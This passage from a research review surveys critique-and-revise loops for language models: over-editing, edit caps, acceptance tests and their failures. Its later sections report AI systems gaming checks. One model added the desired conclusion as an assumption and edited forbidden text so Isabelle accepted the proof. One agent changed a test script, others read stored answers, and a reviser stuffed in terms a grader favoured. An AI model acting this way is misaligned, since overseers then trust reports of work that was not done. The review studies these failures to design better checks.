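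Training reduced excess editing further, but the results depended on the training method. Zhu and colleagues first trained a small model, Qwen3-4B, to copy examples of minimal repairs. It fixed 93.2% of bugs of the types it had practiced on but only 45.8% of bugs of new types, and its score on a general coding test fell from 32.6% to 17.7%. Reinforcement learning worked better. It rewarded repairs that passed the tests and penalized excess edits so heavily that a passing repair with an excess above 0.3 scored lower than a failed one. The model trained this way fixed 78.2% of bugs of new types with an average excess of 0.050, and kept its general coding ability. When the reward depended only on passing the tests, the model fixed 73.5% of these bugs with an excess of 0.189.

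All these results come from code, where automatic tests can show whether a repair works. Models probably also rewrite too much when revising written reasoning, and instructing them to preserve the original probably helps somewhat there too, because neither effect depends on anything specific to Python. The training results are less likely to carry over, since the reward relied on automatic tests and a known smallest repair.

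Over-editing is also likely to be more dangerous in a proof, because the loop can't run tests and has to rely on a critic that may miss new errors. If each rewritten step has an independent 1% chance of containing a new error, rewriting 30 steps carries a 26% risk of introducing at least one.

### Misapplying a correct criticism

A reviser can also fail when the criticism is correct. *In-Place Feedback* (Choi, Lee and colleagues, 2025) found that a model given a correction as a new message sometimes ignores it and repeats its old answer. In other cases, the model makes the correction but then reasons wrongly from it, or introduces an error into a part that was right. The researchers suspect that these failures arise because the model rewrites the whole response.

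Their alternative is to edit the draft directly. In the divisibility example, a person would change 17 to 16 in step 3, delete steps 4 and 5 because they depend on step 3, and let the model continue from there. The model can't damage steps 1 and 2, because it doesn't rewrite them.

To test this without people, Choi and colleagues gave GPT-5-mini the correct solution and had it find and correct the earliest serious error in each response. They then either sent the correction to the original model as a message or edited the response directly, replacing the faulty sentence and deleting everything after it. Over ten turns, direct editing gave higher accuracy than messages for all three models on mathematics, general knowledge and graduate-level science. On the science questions, Gemma 3 4B reached 53% with direct editing, almost twice its accuracy with messages. Direct editing also used 79% fewer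 tokens, because the model did not keep regenerating text or rereading a growing conversation.

Choi and colleagues used 573 logic puzzles to measure both whether models apply corrections and whether they preserve what was already right, because final accuracy shows neither. Each puzzle is a grid with one correct value per cell, and a program told the model the right values for up to two or four of its wrong cells. When the corrections came as messages, the models at first applied them fairly well but made some correct cells wrong. In later turns, they preserved more of the correct cells but applied fewer of the corrections.

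Direct editing kept the models responsive to corrections for longer, and they fixed more errors that the feedback had not mentioned. In the early turns, however, it did worse than messages at both applying corrections and preserving correct cells. Choi and colleagues suggest that the edited text still contained other wrong steps, and the model then built on them. When the feedback covered every wrong cell, direct editing was usually better on both measures, so an incomplete critique may weaken the method.

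Even in a new conversation, where the model saw only its latest answer and the feedback, it still often failed to apply the corrections.

The three models had only 4 to 8 billion parameters, and the feedback came from a program or model that had access to the right answer. An ordinary critic is less reliable, and direct editing could make its false alarms more harmful. If the critic mistakenly writes 34 into step 2, the reviser has to continue from the wrong number, whereas a good reviser could have rejected the same claim if the critic had sent it as a message.

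### Telling a bad critic from a bad reviser

When a loop performs badly, the final score doesn't show whether the critic or the reviser is at fault. *LEDGE* (Agarwal, Gangrade and colleagues, 2026) separated the two for AI-generated images by giving the reviser correct criticism. In its loop, a critic compares an image with the description it should match and writes an instruction for an image editor to carry out. Because the benchmark specifies what each image must contain and records what is wrong with it, the researchers could write a correct instruction for nearly every failure, such as to add two handbags so that there are exactly four.

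They tested several sources of instructions with the same editor and the same 2,212 images, of which 1,324 were wrong and 888 were right.

| Source of the instructions | Repairs (of 1,324) | Regressions (of 888) |
|---|---|---|
| One generic instruction for every image | 246 (18.6%) | 63 (7.1%) |
| Original critic | 226 (17.1%) | 23 (2.6%) |
| Critic trained on correct instructions | 420 (31.7%) | 18 (2.0%) |
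| Perfect instructions | 512 (38.7%) | 0 |

Perfect instructions more than doubled the original critic's repairs, so the critic was limiting the loop. But 812 failures remained, including about 69% of the 1,098 that the original critic had left. Images with the wrong number of objects were the hardest to fix. The editor repaired only 19% of them even with perfect instructions, so a better critic can do little for these images. A second editor gave a similar overall result, leaving 61% of the failures unrepaired.

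Counting repairs and regressions separately shows that the original critic helped mainly by leaving correct images alone. The generic instruction repaired slightly more images than the original critic but spoiled nearly three times as many. The original critic requested edits to only 65 correct images, but 23 of these false alarms (35%) led to edits that made the image wrong.

A perfect critic never asks for changes to a correct image, so the zero regressions under perfect instructions don't show that the editor is harmless. Among the images the editor failed to repair, 9.5% ended up violating a requirement they had met before.

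Errors in the benchmark also affect the counts. A human annotator confirmed only 72 of 100 sampled repairs from the trained critic and the perfect instructions. The perfect instructions are also not a strict upper limit, because there can be several ways to correct an image. The original critic repaired 226 images, including 56 that stayed wrong under the perfect instructions.

The same method could work for proofs. A researcher could plant an error in a sound proof, tell the reviser where it is and how to correct it, and count both the repaired proofs and the sound steps that the reviser damaged. A separate test could present false objections to sound proofs and measure how often the reviser accepts them. Jiang and colleagues' experiment with exact feedback did something similar for texts with word-count requirements. If a reviser handles perfect criticism well but the loop still fails,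 the critic needs improvement.

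## What does a limit on edits per round do?

An edit cap limits how much a reviser may change in one round. It is meant to reduce over-editing, but it doesn't make any single edit safer. If a proof needs ten corrections, a reviser limited to three per round still has to make all ten. The cap helps if the system makes the most valuable edits first and stops before the rest, or if it checks each small group of edits and undoes the harmful ones. *SKILLOPT* (Yang, Gong et al., 2026) compared a capped loop with an uncapped one and found a small gain from the cap, much of it no larger than the variation between runs. The loops edited instructions for an AI agent, not a proof.

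### From many proposals to a few edits

SkillOpt improves a "skill", a short document of instructions that an agent reads before each task. The model that does the tasks stays the same, while a second model critiques and revises the document.

In each step, the agent attempts a batch of tasks, 40 by default. The second model reads the failures and successes separately, in groups of eight, and may propose up to four edits after each group. An edit adds, replaces or deletes a passage. A step can therefore produce about 20 proposed edits, of which at most four are selected.

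Many of these proposals overlap or conflict, so the model first merges them. It keeps the best-worded version of any duplicates, settles contradictions and makes sure no two edits touch the same passage. Edits that correct failures take priority over edits that reinforce successes. The model then ranks the remaining edits and keeps the top four. It is instructed to prefer edits that address frequent failures, fill gaps in the document, state general rules and give concrete guidance.

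SkillOpt applies the chosen edits together and tests the new document on a separate set of tasks. It keeps the new version only if the score rises, so it rejects ties. After a rejection, it records the failed edits and the drop in score, and it can use that record when proposing later edits in the same pass through the training tasks.

A loop for proofs could work much the same way. Several fresh critics would review the draft, a model would merge their objections, and the reviser would act on the few most serious ones. Without merging, five copies of one objection could use up the whole cap.

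Edits to a proof would be harder to rank. SkillOpt can count how many tasks failed for the same reason, which is a fair guide to how useful an edit would be. A critic of a proof has to judge from the text alone which objection is fatal. Even GPT-6 Astra, the strongest critic in the K2 Team's test, often got an issue's severity or location wrong, so under a cap that relied on such labels, the few allowed edits could easily go to the wrong problems.

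### What counts as one edit?

How much of a cap a repair uses depends on what counts as one edit. Correcting the divisibility draft means changing 17 to 16 in two places, 66 to 67 in two places, and 34 to 33. That is five changed numbers, three edited steps, or one block if the reviser replaces steps 3 to 5 together. A cap of three would allow the repair if each step or block counts as one edit, but not if each changed number does.

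SkillOpt counts operations, so adding one word and adding a page each use one edit. In an alternative mode, the cap applies to suggestions, and the model rewrites the whole document in response to the chosen ones, so a cap of four doesn't limit how much text changes.

Another method is to compare the old and new versions and count each unbroken run of changed words as one block. A reviser can get around this by replacing two distant sentences and everything between them, which counts as one block instead of two but rewrites more text.

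A limit on the share of text changed closes that gap. *RINI* (Du, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses one in a system that corrects research proposals. The system may make at most four replacements, and each must quote a passage of at most 1,100 characters that occurs exactly once in the original. For all but very short proposals, the replaced passages together may cover at most 35% of the original, and the revised proposal must have at least 75% of the original word count. But each replacement may be 1,600 characters long even if it replaces a single sentence, so four sentences could become 6,400 characters of new text within these rules.

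A limit can also apply to the amount of new text. *MemMend* (Shi and Li, 2026) describes a system that corrects answers to questions about long conversations. The system may make one to three replacements per answer, and some types of correction also have a limit on new words, such as four for a correction about who said something and eight for one that makes a date more precise. Only words that weren't already in the answer count, so changing "Ann called Bob" to "Bob called Ann" adds none, although it reverses the meaning. Changing A ≤ B to B ≤ A in a proof would likewise reverse the claim without adding any new symbols.

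None of these counts measures how much an edit can damage an argument. Changing the minus sign to a plus in step 4 of the divisibility draft alters one character and makes the result wrong. A size limit helps prevent over-editing by restricting how much sound text the reviser can rewrite, but it allows small changes whether or not they break the argument.

### A simple model of the cap

A small calculation shows when a cap should help. The numbers are illustrative. Suppose that each edit has a 5% chance of adding an error, independently of the others. The chance that a group of edits adds no errors is then

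$$0.95^{10} \approx 0.60 \text{ for ten edits}, \qquad 0.95^{3} \approx 0.86 \text{ for three}$$

This argument for a cap of three is weaker than it looks, because it compares different amounts of work. If the draft needs all ten edits, the reviser will make them in four rounds of three, three, three and one. The chance that all four rounds are clean is again 0.60.

The cap does reduce the risk of new errors if some of the edits are unnecessary. Suppose the cap is three edits and the critic raises ten objections, three of them real errors and seven quibbles or false alarms. A perfect ranking puts the real errors first, so the reviser fixes all three and has an 86% chance of adding no new error. If the ranking is no better than chance, three edits fix an average of 0.9 real errors, and the chance of selecting all three is only 1 in 120. If the loop continues and the reviser acts on the other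 seven objections when the critic repeats them, the risk will be the same as without the cap.

The other way to gain is to check every round. Suppose a perfect check detects any new error, and the system then undoes the whole round and tries again. With *k* edits per round, a round survives with probability 0.95 to the power *k*. To complete ten good edits, the system needs on average

$$\frac{10}{0.95^{k}} \text{ attempted edits} \qquad \text{and} \qquad \frac{10}{k \times 0.95^{k}} \text{ checks}$$

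| Edits per round | Edits attempted | Checks |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10.5 | 10.5 |
| 2 | 11.1 | 5.5 |
| 5 | 12.9 | 2.6 |
| 10 | 16.7 | 1.7 |

Small rounds waste fewer edits because one bad edit takes fewer good ones down with it. But they need many more checks, and a careful check of a long proof may cost more than the edit itself. If a check costs *c* times as much as an edit and each edit goes wrong with probability *p*, the cost per successful edit is proportional to

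$$\frac{1 + c/k}{(1-p)^{k}}$$

There is no reason to expect one limit on edits per round to suit every loop. If 5% of edits go wrong, the limit that takes the least total work is four edits when a check takes as much work as an edit, and ten when it takes ten times as much. If 20% go wrong, those limits fall to two and three.

These gains depend on how reliably the check catches errors. If it misses 30% of the rounds that added an error but never rejects a clean one, the final draft is free of new errors 85% of the time with single edits and 83% with one batch of ten. Smaller rounds still reduce wasted work here, but they barely improve the final draft.

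### A capped loop against an uncapped one

Yang and colleagues tested SkillOpt's cap on three benchmarks, using GPT-5.5 both to do the tasks and to edit the instructions. SearchQA has factual questions with search results, SpreadsheetBench has spreadsheet tasks, and LiveMathematicianBench has multiple-choice questions about research-level theorems. The default cap starts at four edits and shrinks to two. The table shows the percentage of test tasks the agent got right after training.

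| Edit cap | SearchQA | SpreadsheetBench | LiveMathematicianBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main comparison: 4 (default) | 87.1 | 77.5 | 61.3 |
| Main comparison: "dynamic" | 85.8 | 71.8 | 54.0 |
| Main comparison: none | 84.6 | 75.7 | 57.3 |
| Separate sweep: 1 | 85.5 | 77.5 | 62.1 |
| Separate sweep: 2 | 86.7 | 77.5 | 60.5 |
| Separate sweep: 4 | 86.5 | 78.2 | 56.5 |
| Separate sweep: 8 | 87.0 | 73.6 | 66.9 |
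| Separate sweep: 16 | 86.8 | 78.2 | 65.3 |

In the main comparison, the default cap of four edits per round beat no cap by 2.5, 1.8 and 4.0 points, the last on the mathematics questions. But in the sweep, another run with the same cap scored only 56.5 on those questions, below the uncapped run. The two capped runs differ by 4.8 points, more than the 4.0-point gap between the capped and uncapped runs in the main comparison.

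A difference in settings could explain this, but the paper doesn't report one and describes the sweep as changing only the cap from the default. The schedule for shrinking the cap probably doesn't explain it either, because a run that kept the cap at four throughout scored 62.1.

Other results from the same paper also suggest that the gap between the capped and uncapped runs is due to chance. The mathematics benchmark has only 35 training questions, so runs with batches of 40, 56 and the full set should be nearly the same experiment, yet they scored 61.3%, 56.5% and 53.2%. The percentages fit a test set of 124 questions, in which case the capped and uncapped runs would differ by five questions.

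On SpreadsheetBench, the uncapped run scored higher than the run capped at eight edits per round. The best evidence for a cap comes from SearchQA, where every capped run scored 0.9 to 2.5 points higher than the uncapped one. But there was only one uncapped run, and its score may have been low by chance.

Yang and colleagues conclude that any moderate limit on edits per round beats having none. But in their own tests, a limit of four did not do so on mathematics, and a limit of eight did not do so on spreadsheets. The scores also don't show that tighter limits are better, since a limit of 16 did about as well as a limit of one or two on every benchmark.

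The cap also had few chances to affect the final documents. In the main GPT-5.5 runs, each document came from one to four accepted updates, with only one for mathematics. SkillOpt's acceptance test blocked all other proposed updates. The uncapped run used the same test, so the comparison shows what a cap adds to a loop that already rejects harmful revisions. Yang and colleagues did not report any runs without the acceptance test, capped or uncapped.

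Another part of SkillOpt had a much larger effect on spreadsheets. After each pass through the training tasks, the system runs the same sample of tasks under the old and new documents and records which results improved and which worsened. It writes the lessons into a protected section that ordinary edits can't change, and keeps separate notes on which kinds of edits have helped. Removing both features lowered the spreadsheet score from 77.5 to 55.0. Removing only the separate notes lowered it by 1.8 points, so most of the loss came from removing the comparison and its protected section. On the other two benchmarks, removing both features lowered scores by less than two points.

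Errors also do less damage in instructions than in proofs, because a poor rule in a skill document may spoil only some tasks, while one false step can invalidate a whole proof.

### Shrinking caps

A cap can start high and shrink over time, on the theory that early drafts need large changes and later ones need only polish. SkillOpt's results don't show a benefit from this. A constant cap scored 87.3, 80.7 and 62.1 on the three benchmarks, while the default cap, which shrinks along a curve, scored 87.1, 77.5 and 61.3. A cap that shrank in a straight line scored 87.2, 72.9 and 62.9.

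*DUET* (Gao, Pal and colleagues, 2026) adopts SkillOpt's procedure with a shrinking cap. It improves two sets of instructions, one for an agent that does tasks and one for a grader that scores and criticizes the agent's work. It tests both sets on a labeled validation set after every round and returns the best version of each at the end, so a bad late revision doesn't have to end up in the result.

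DUET's agent outscored SkillOpt's on all four benchmarks when both systems began with the same basic grader. On a benchmark of financial questions, for example, DUET's agent scored 96.5% and SkillOpt's scored 94.0%. Both systems cap their edits, so the comparison doesn't show whether the cap helped. The main difference between the systems is that DUET also improves the grader.

DUET normally revises only the agent or only the grader in each round. In another test, more relevant to edit limits, Gao and colleagues let it revise both in every round. The agent's score on the financial questions fell from 96.5% to 95.4%, and the grader's agreement with reference judgments about which of two answers was better fell from 75.0% to 70.1%. They suggest that changing one thing at a time makes it easier to tell which change caused an improvement. The same reasoning supports making few edits per round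 in a proof loop, provided that the effect of each round is measured.

A limit on edits per round can still allow a large early correction. In another test, Gao and colleagues started DUET with deliberately harmful instructions. DUET removed them in the first update, and the agent's score eventually rose from 91.1% to 95.8%.

### Testing several edits together

In *KARMA*, Miao, Rong and colleagues (2026) describe an Alibaba advertising system that uses a loop to maintain an agent's written knowledge. The agent recommends changes to budgets, bids and advertised products. In each cycle, a critic compares successful and failed recommendations and makes up to six proposals. A reviser checks the proposals against the existing knowledge and makes at most three edits, which the loop tests together. The reviser's instructions favor making no edits when it is uncertain.

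KARMA tests the edits together on 160 validation cases. It keeps them if the score rises by at least one point on a 100-point scale, and otherwise restores the previous version. In one cycle, Kimi-K3 flagged some rules about budgets as too rigid, deleted two rules and rewrote a third. The validation score fell from 41.25 to 34.38, and the system undid all three edits. In another cycle, Qwen3.8-Max turned two of its critic's six proposals into three new rules. The score rose from 36.88 to 48.75, and the system kept them.

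Testing several edits together can't show which one was responsible for the result. One of Kimi-K3's three edits may have been useful, but the system lost it along with the harmful ones. Testing each edit separately would show which edits were harmful, but could triple the number of validation runs, and a full cycle already takes about 41 million tokens and four and a half hours. This is the same trade-off as in the simple model, with realistic token and time requirements.

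The check was imperfect too. Across 18 combinations of model and product category, the average score on cases that KARMA had never used rose from 30.19 to 39.15, but in two combinations the final knowledge scored 3.13 and 1.88 points lower than the original. In both, the check had accepted a single set of edits, which raised the score on the validation cases but lowered it on the new ones.

Miao and colleagues never varied the limit of three, but they compared KARMA with other ways of proposing edits under the same acceptance test. One of these, Self-Harness, proposes a minimal edit for the largest group of failures. On new cases in two product categories, Self-Harness changed the score by −2.5 and +2.5 points, while KARMA raised it by 15.9 and 18.1. Small edits and a rollback rule therefore don't guarantee a good result when the proposals are weak. The comparison doesn't show that minimal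 edits are worse, because the methods differ in several ways, including what evidence they use.

### Small edits to written drafts

SkillOpt, DUET and KARMA do not edit finished reasoning. MemMend and RINI revise written drafts, but neither study compares different limits on the number of edits or involves proofs, so the best number of edits per round for a proof is still unknown. MemMend and RINI do provide evidence on a related question, whether a few local replacements work better than a full rewrite.

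Shi and Li tested MemMend on 1,986 questions about ten long conversations. When they removed the limits on new words but kept the limit of three replacements, the overlap with reference answers fell from 67.2% to 66.8% and the score from an AI judge fell from 88.4 to 88.2. Both differences could be due to chance.

They also compared local replacements with rewriting the whole answer, using the same evidence and revising the same answers. Local replacements raised the overlap with reference answers by 0.8 points. The judge scored them 0.3 points lower, which again could be chance. For these short answers, limiting edits to local replacements made little difference to quality.

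The contrast looks much larger on another benchmark, which has 451 questions about an agent's past activity. The first drafts answered 183 questions correctly. MemMend's editor reviewed every draft with its usual limits and raised the total to 185. A general revision of the same first drafts lowered it from 183 to 152, because it corrected three wrong answers but made 34 right ones wrong.

The limit on replacements probably isn't the main reason for that gap. When Shi and Li allowed full rewrites, but only of answers that a simple rule had flagged as likely to need work, 184 answers were correct, compared with 186 for local replacements under the same rule. Most of the damage from the general revision therefore seems to have come from its less careful prompt or from revising answers that should have been left alone.

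RINI provides stronger evidence for local edits to longer texts. Du and colleagues studied AI-written research proposals that presented an earlier paper's method as new. A good revision credits the earlier paper and keeps the research plan. RINI first lists the proposal's claims and matches them to passages in the earlier paper. It then checks whether that paper also covers anything the proposal still presents as new. Finally, it makes at most four local replacements.

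Five human annotators compared revisions of the same 360 proposals made by three methods, all of which used GPT-6 Sol. The annotators did not know which method had produced each revision. The table shows success rates for the 240 proposals that they judged to need correction in all three comparisons, with each of the 30 research tasks weighted equally.

| Method | Successful repairs | Revisions with a new error about credit or novelty (of 360) | Technical method fully preserved (of 360) |
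|---|---|---|---|
| Direct revision without the earlier paper | 11.7% | 16 | 359 |
| Direct revision with the earlier paper | 39.1% | 29 | 344 |
| RINI | 72.2% | 0 | 358 |

The last two rows give the most useful comparison because both methods had the same evidence. Direct revision, which rewrote the whole proposal, introduced 29 new errors about credit or novelty and lost part of the technical method in 15 cases. RINI introduced no such errors and lost part of the method once. We would expect this result if local edits protect the text around them.

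But RINI also had a separate step for checking the claims, which may account for much of its higher repair rate. Du and colleagues did not test the same checking step followed by a full rewrite, or RINI with a different number of replacements. The result therefore supports the procedure as a whole but doesn't show how much the cap contributed.

The human judgments have weaknesses too. Only one person assessed each revision. For 88 of the 360 original proposals, the annotators gave different answers about whether the original needed correction, depending on whether they saw it beside RINI's revision or beside the direct revision made with the same evidence. Excluding those 88 barely changed RINI's lead in the share of final texts that needed no further correction. In a smaller check where reviewers saw only the final text, 24 of 30 RINI proposals needed no further correction, compared with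 19 of 30 from direct revision.

Annotators also recorded another kind of substantial technical problem in 121 of RINI's final texts and 92 of the direct revisions. Those problems may have been in the originals, and a method that changes little will leave them in place. The final proposals were therefore not necessarily sound, even with no new errors about credit or novelty.

RINI's limits also blocked some repairs. A program rejected RINI's edits to 67 proposals and kept the originals. In 30 cases the edits replaced too much of the text, and in four a single edit was too long. Another 23 failed because a quoted passage wasn't unique or a replacement was empty, and ten because they touched a protected heading. Annotators later judged that 44 of the 67 proposals still had the original problem. Those 44 were the only proposals that clearly needed a repair and got none from RINI.

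## Where does a limit on edits fail, and what must be added?

An edit cap can block a needed repair, as RINI's limits sometimes did. It can also let through only part of a repair. When the steps of an argument depend on one another, a partial repair can leave the draft less coherent than before.

### When one correction forces others

Suppose a loop may edit only one step of the divisibility draft in each round. In the first round, the reviser corrects the count of multiples of 6 in step 3 from 17 to 16. Step 4 still subtracts 17, so the draft is now inconsistent. In the second round, the reviser corrects step 4 to 50 + 33 − 16 = 67, but step 5 still subtracts 66 from 100. The draft becomes consistent again only in the third round, when the reviser changes step 5 to subtract 67.

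The two contradictory drafts can keep the loop from completing the repair. A critic that sees 16 in one step and 17 in the next may flag the wrong one, and the reviser may then change the 16 back. An acceptance test can also block the repair. If the test passes only drafts with both final answers right, correcting step 3 alone does not improve the result, so a loop that rejects ties, as SkillOpt does, will undo the correction every time the reviser makes it.

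A cap of three steps would solve this example only if the reviser finds every step that depends on the change. Kikuta (2026), in *What Else Needs Fixing?*, tested this on itineraries, invoices, project schedules and similar documents from simulated conversations. The user asks for one local change, and the model must make it, update everything that depends on it, and leave the rest unchanged. Given the document and the conversation, six models completed 68.3% to 93.0% of the 120 test tasks in a single pass. Most of their errors were missed changes, not unnecessary ones.

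Reviewing the answer four more times raised completion by 0.5% to 8.2%. With the same number of calls, writing four separate answers and having the model choose one raised completion by 3.3% to 12.5%. Keeping only the changes that appeared in all five samples lowered completion by 13.2% to 21.3%, because it discarded needed changes that appeared in only some of them. A loop that requires its critics to agree before acting could lose corrections in the same way.

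Dependencies in prose can be harder to see. In *EditPropBench*, Kruthof (2026) changed one fact in artificial research papers and measured whether models updated the claims that depended on it. In one paper, a dataset shrinks from 215 documents to 80, so phrases such as "a few hundred items" become false even though they don't contain the number 215. Models updated repeated numbers almost perfectly, but five systems updated only 14.8% to 70.5% of the sentences that depended on the fact but expressed it more loosely. A proof might have the same problem if a revision changes a bound but leaves in place a remark, based on the old bound, that an error term is negligible.

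Changing one fact required updating about 16 other sentences on average. With a limit of four sentences per round, such a paper would contradict itself for three rounds even if the reviser missed nothing. The papers were synthetic and a model did part of the scoring, but Kruthof's automatic search of 199 real papers on language technology found claims of this kind in 37% of them.

### When the whole approach is wrong

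Small edits can't fix a proof whose central idea fails, and a loop may not detect that failure. ProofCouncil sometimes kept patching the same spot. *An Empirical Study on Failures in Automated Issue Solving* (2025) describes coding agents that repeatedly edit one fragment, changing variable names without fixing the defect.

Li and Li (2026), in *Repair, Retry, and the Cost of Hindsight*, compared repairing a failed proof with starting over, and checked the proofs in Lean. The table shows how many difficult problems each model solved in four attempts. In the last three rows, the model's input also included a notice that an earlier attempt had failed.

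| What the model saw besides the problem | Qwen3.6-27B (of 167) | DeepSeek-Prover-V2-7B (of 137) |
|---|---|---|
| An instruction to write a correct proof | 45 | 34 |
| The instruction and its own failed proof | 18 | 14 |
| The instruction, its failed proof and the error message | 40 | 12 |
| The instruction and a failed proof of another theorem | 42 | 33 |

The models solved fewer than half as many problems when they were shown their own failed proof. Qwen copied the failed proof in 16.6% of its attempts and DeepSeek-Prover in 60.8%. A failed proof of some other theorem did much less harm, so prompt length doesn't explain the drop. The error message helped Qwen recover, mostly where the failed proof used outdated Lean syntax.

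Li and Li then let each model make up to 64 attempts on 11 problems. Qwen succeeded in 44.5% of runs when it kept repairing with error messages and 62.8% when it made independent attempts, a difference that could be due to chance. For DeepSeek-Prover the figures were 24.5% and 75.3%, a gap that is hard to explain by chance. Both models are small, Qwen ran with its reasoning switched off, and many of the failures were unrelated to the overall approach. But the results show how a failed draft can draw a model back to the same mistakes.

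An older study tried to predict when to restart. Adnan and Kuhn (2025), in *The Debugging Decay Index*, modeled the effectiveness of the *t*-th attempt to debug a program as

$$E(t) = E_0\,e^{-\lambda t}$$

where λ is the rate of decline. Effectiveness then halves every ln 2/λ attempts. For the model Phi-4, λ was 0.77, so its effectiveness halved in about 0.9 attempts and fell by 80% in about 2.1. Adnan and Kuhn propose clearing the conversation once the loss passes a chosen threshold, and report that well-timed restarts helped. The decline alone doesn't prove that a restart is needed, because the easy bugs get fixed first.

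A loop can also switch approaches too readily. The study of coding agents describes agents that dropped an approach after one failure and tried an unrelated one, leaving incompatible fixes in different parts of the program. A restart should therefore replace the old draft rather than add a new strategy to it.

### When the model ignores the cap

Instructions can reduce over-editing, as Zhu and colleagues found, but a model may not follow a limit stated only in the prompt. Tao, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *How Should Diffusion Language Models Edit Code?*, tried to enforce a limit of one edit per round. They used a small diffusion language model, which fills in masked text in any order instead of writing from left to right. Of their 210 code-editing tasks, 68 needed a change in one place and 142 in several.

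In each of up to five rounds, the model had to propose exactly one edit or signal a stop. If it proposed more than one edit, a program ended the run, which happened in 111 of the 210 runs. Tao and colleagues call this a "protocol mismatch", since they had trained the model to give all its edits at once. Under a looser rule, the model could propose several edits, but the program applied only the first usable one and then prompted the model again.

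| Method | One place to change | Several places to change |
|---|---|---|
| All edits at once | 48.5% | 11.3% |
| Exactly one edit per round, up to 5 rounds | 35.3% | 4.9% |
| First usable edit only, 1 round | 48.5% | 5.6% |
| First usable edit only, up to 5 rounds | 36.8% | 11.3% |

On tasks with several places to change, five rounds of single edits did no better than one answer with no limit on edits. In 49 of the 142 cases, the first round made the program worse by breaking the syntax or increasing the number of places that still needed a change. On tasks with one place to change, the number solved fell from 33 after one round to 25 after five. The loop kept prompting for edits to programs that already worked, and had no acceptance test to reject edits that broke them.

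This model is too weak for us to infer much about current systems from its success rates. GPT-4o, a general-purpose model far older than today's best, solved 72.4% of a comparable set of 105 tasks by rewriting the whole file. A model trained to make one edit at a time might also stay within the limit.

Another experiment by Tao and colleagues shows that the best edit covers every place that has to change and very little else. When they told the model exactly which regions to change, it solved 25.4% of the tasks with several places to change. Leaving out one required region cut this to 6.3%. Widening every region by one line on each side cut it to 7.7%, because the model then had to regenerate code that was already correct. Adding one unnecessary region did less harm, cutting it to 20.4%.

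More rounds don't make a model's edits smaller. *Precise Debugging Benchmark* (2026) reports that models fixed more bugs when they had up to three further attempts, but their edits usually became no more precise, and sometimes became less so. Precision was often worse when models were given test results than when they revised without them.

The cap in the prompt must also match the one in the program. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (Wahi, 2026) describes loops that revise AI agents' instructions. The reviser's prompt allowed four edits and three new examples per turn, but the program rejected anything above two edits or one example. A reviser could therefore follow its prompt and still have its changes rejected. Two of the 13 interventions that Wahi recorded fit this pattern.

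### Small edits that change the claim

Adding one assumption to a theorem is a small edit, but it can make the theorem trivial. In *CAPRI*, Woodcock, Leite and colleagues (2026) looked for such changes when GPT-5.6 Sol repaired 12 failed proofs in Isabelle, a proof assistant similar to Lean. They ran each proof three times under each of five workflows, for 180 runs in total. Isabelle accepted the final version in 144 runs, but in six of those the model had changed text it was not allowed to change.

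One of the six added the desired conclusion as an assumption, which made the proof immediate. The other five deleted text near the proof. Isabelle correctly accepted all six, because it checks only the file it receives and doesn't compare it with the original. All six came from workflows that allowed repeated attempts and edits to the whole file, and they made up 8.7% of the accepted versions from those workflows.

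CAPRI therefore accepts a revision only if Isabelle accepts the proof and a separate program confirms that the revision stayed within its permitted region. The program does this by comparing every character outside that region with the original. It also checks that the theorem is still there and that the file contains no forbidden command, such as one that makes Isabelle accept a statement without proof.

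Woodcock and colleagues also tried to prevent the problem by letting the model return only the body of the proof. This produced 29 valid repairs in 36 runs and no violations, while the corresponding workflow with access to the whole file produced 31 valid repairs and three violations. A difference of two repairs in 36 is too small to show that the restriction makes valid repairs less likely, although some proofs need a new lemma or definition elsewhere in the file. They recommend restricting edits to the proof body by default and having a person widen the editable region when a repair requires it. Their evidence comes from a few proofs in their own projects, and all six violations arose in two of the 12 tasks.

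A loop for written proofs could use much of this. A program can compare the text of the theorem, its assumptions and the definitions before and after each round. A critic still has to check whether the revised argument proves that theorem, because comparing text can't establish this.

### Checks that miss the fault

An acceptance test can also pass a revision that leaves the original fault in place. *PatchWrite* (Yang, 2026) presents a tool for revising AI-drafted papers. The reviser may replace one passage of at most 40 lines. A program then typesets the paper and searches the typesetting log for errors, since the software often produces a PDF even after a serious one. Another program checks that each citation is on record and that each reported result appears in the experimental log. If either check fails, the tool restores the previous version.

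Yang planted eight kinds of fault in 24 short manuscripts and had Qwen3.7-plus propose one repair for each of the 192 cases. The tool accepted 75% of the repairs. All 48 failures occurred because the model tried to delete a line by replacing it with nothing, which the edit format doesn't allow. Yang added an instruction to turn such a line into a comment, which doesn't appear in the finished paper. Acceptance rose to 100%, but the share of accepted edits that fixed the fault fell from 93.75% to 84.9%.

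Although the percentage fell, the number of faults fixed rose from 135 to 163 because the tool now accepted many more repairs. Of the 29 accepted edits that still counted as failures, 24 had turned a faulty command into a harmless comment, but Yang's strict text comparison still matched the command's text.

In a more worrying error from the first run, the model replaced an invented citation with a real one from the paper's bibliography that was cited for a different claim. The check passed because the citation existed. A similar check on a proof could confirm that a cited lemma appears earlier in the text, but not that it supports the step.

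PatchWrite also weakens the limit by letting the model rewrite the whole section when its edit fails, so rejecting a small edit can lead to a much larger one. Yang, who is affiliated with the company that uses the tool, recommends counting these fallback rewrites. In a scripted comparison, whole-section rewriting changed an unrelated sentence in all 192 cases, but Yang had written the script to do that. The result shows that the checks can protect the sentence, but not how often a model would change it.

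### Revisions that satisfy the grader

Repeated revision against the same test can raise the score without improving the work. In one of Wahi's loops, a model graded how well an agent explained the problems it found in legal documents, and the grader favored certain terms. The reviser changed the agent's instructions so that every explanation opened with a stock passage full of those terms. The pass rate for explanations rose from 23.1% to 80.0%, but the agent became no better at finding problems.

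Retries encourage this. When Wahi's grader rejected an edit, the reviser could try up to three times with the earlier objections in view. An edit accepted on the third try may be better, or it may only avoid what this grader objects to. Even if the reviser learns nothing from the objections, each retry gives a flawed edit another chance to pass. If a critic has an independent 10% chance of accepting each flawed revision, it will accept at least one of three 27% of the time, and at least one of ten 65% of the time.

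Models also sometimes tamper with the test or use stored answers. One coding agent in the 2025 study changed the test script after its repair failed. Some of Wahi's agents found stored answers and scored 100% on a set of contract problems, but only 68.1% once they couldn't reach the files.

Wahi's remedy is to give the grader less authority. Mechanical checks come first, and the grader can't overrule them. If the grader then approves an edit, the system reruns the agent on its tasks and restores the old instructions if the pass rate falls. Six of the 13 recorded interventions were such rollbacks, and one of them reversed an edit that had cut the pass rate from 88.9% to 33.3%. These results come from single runs of private systems, but they show that approved edits can do measurable damage.

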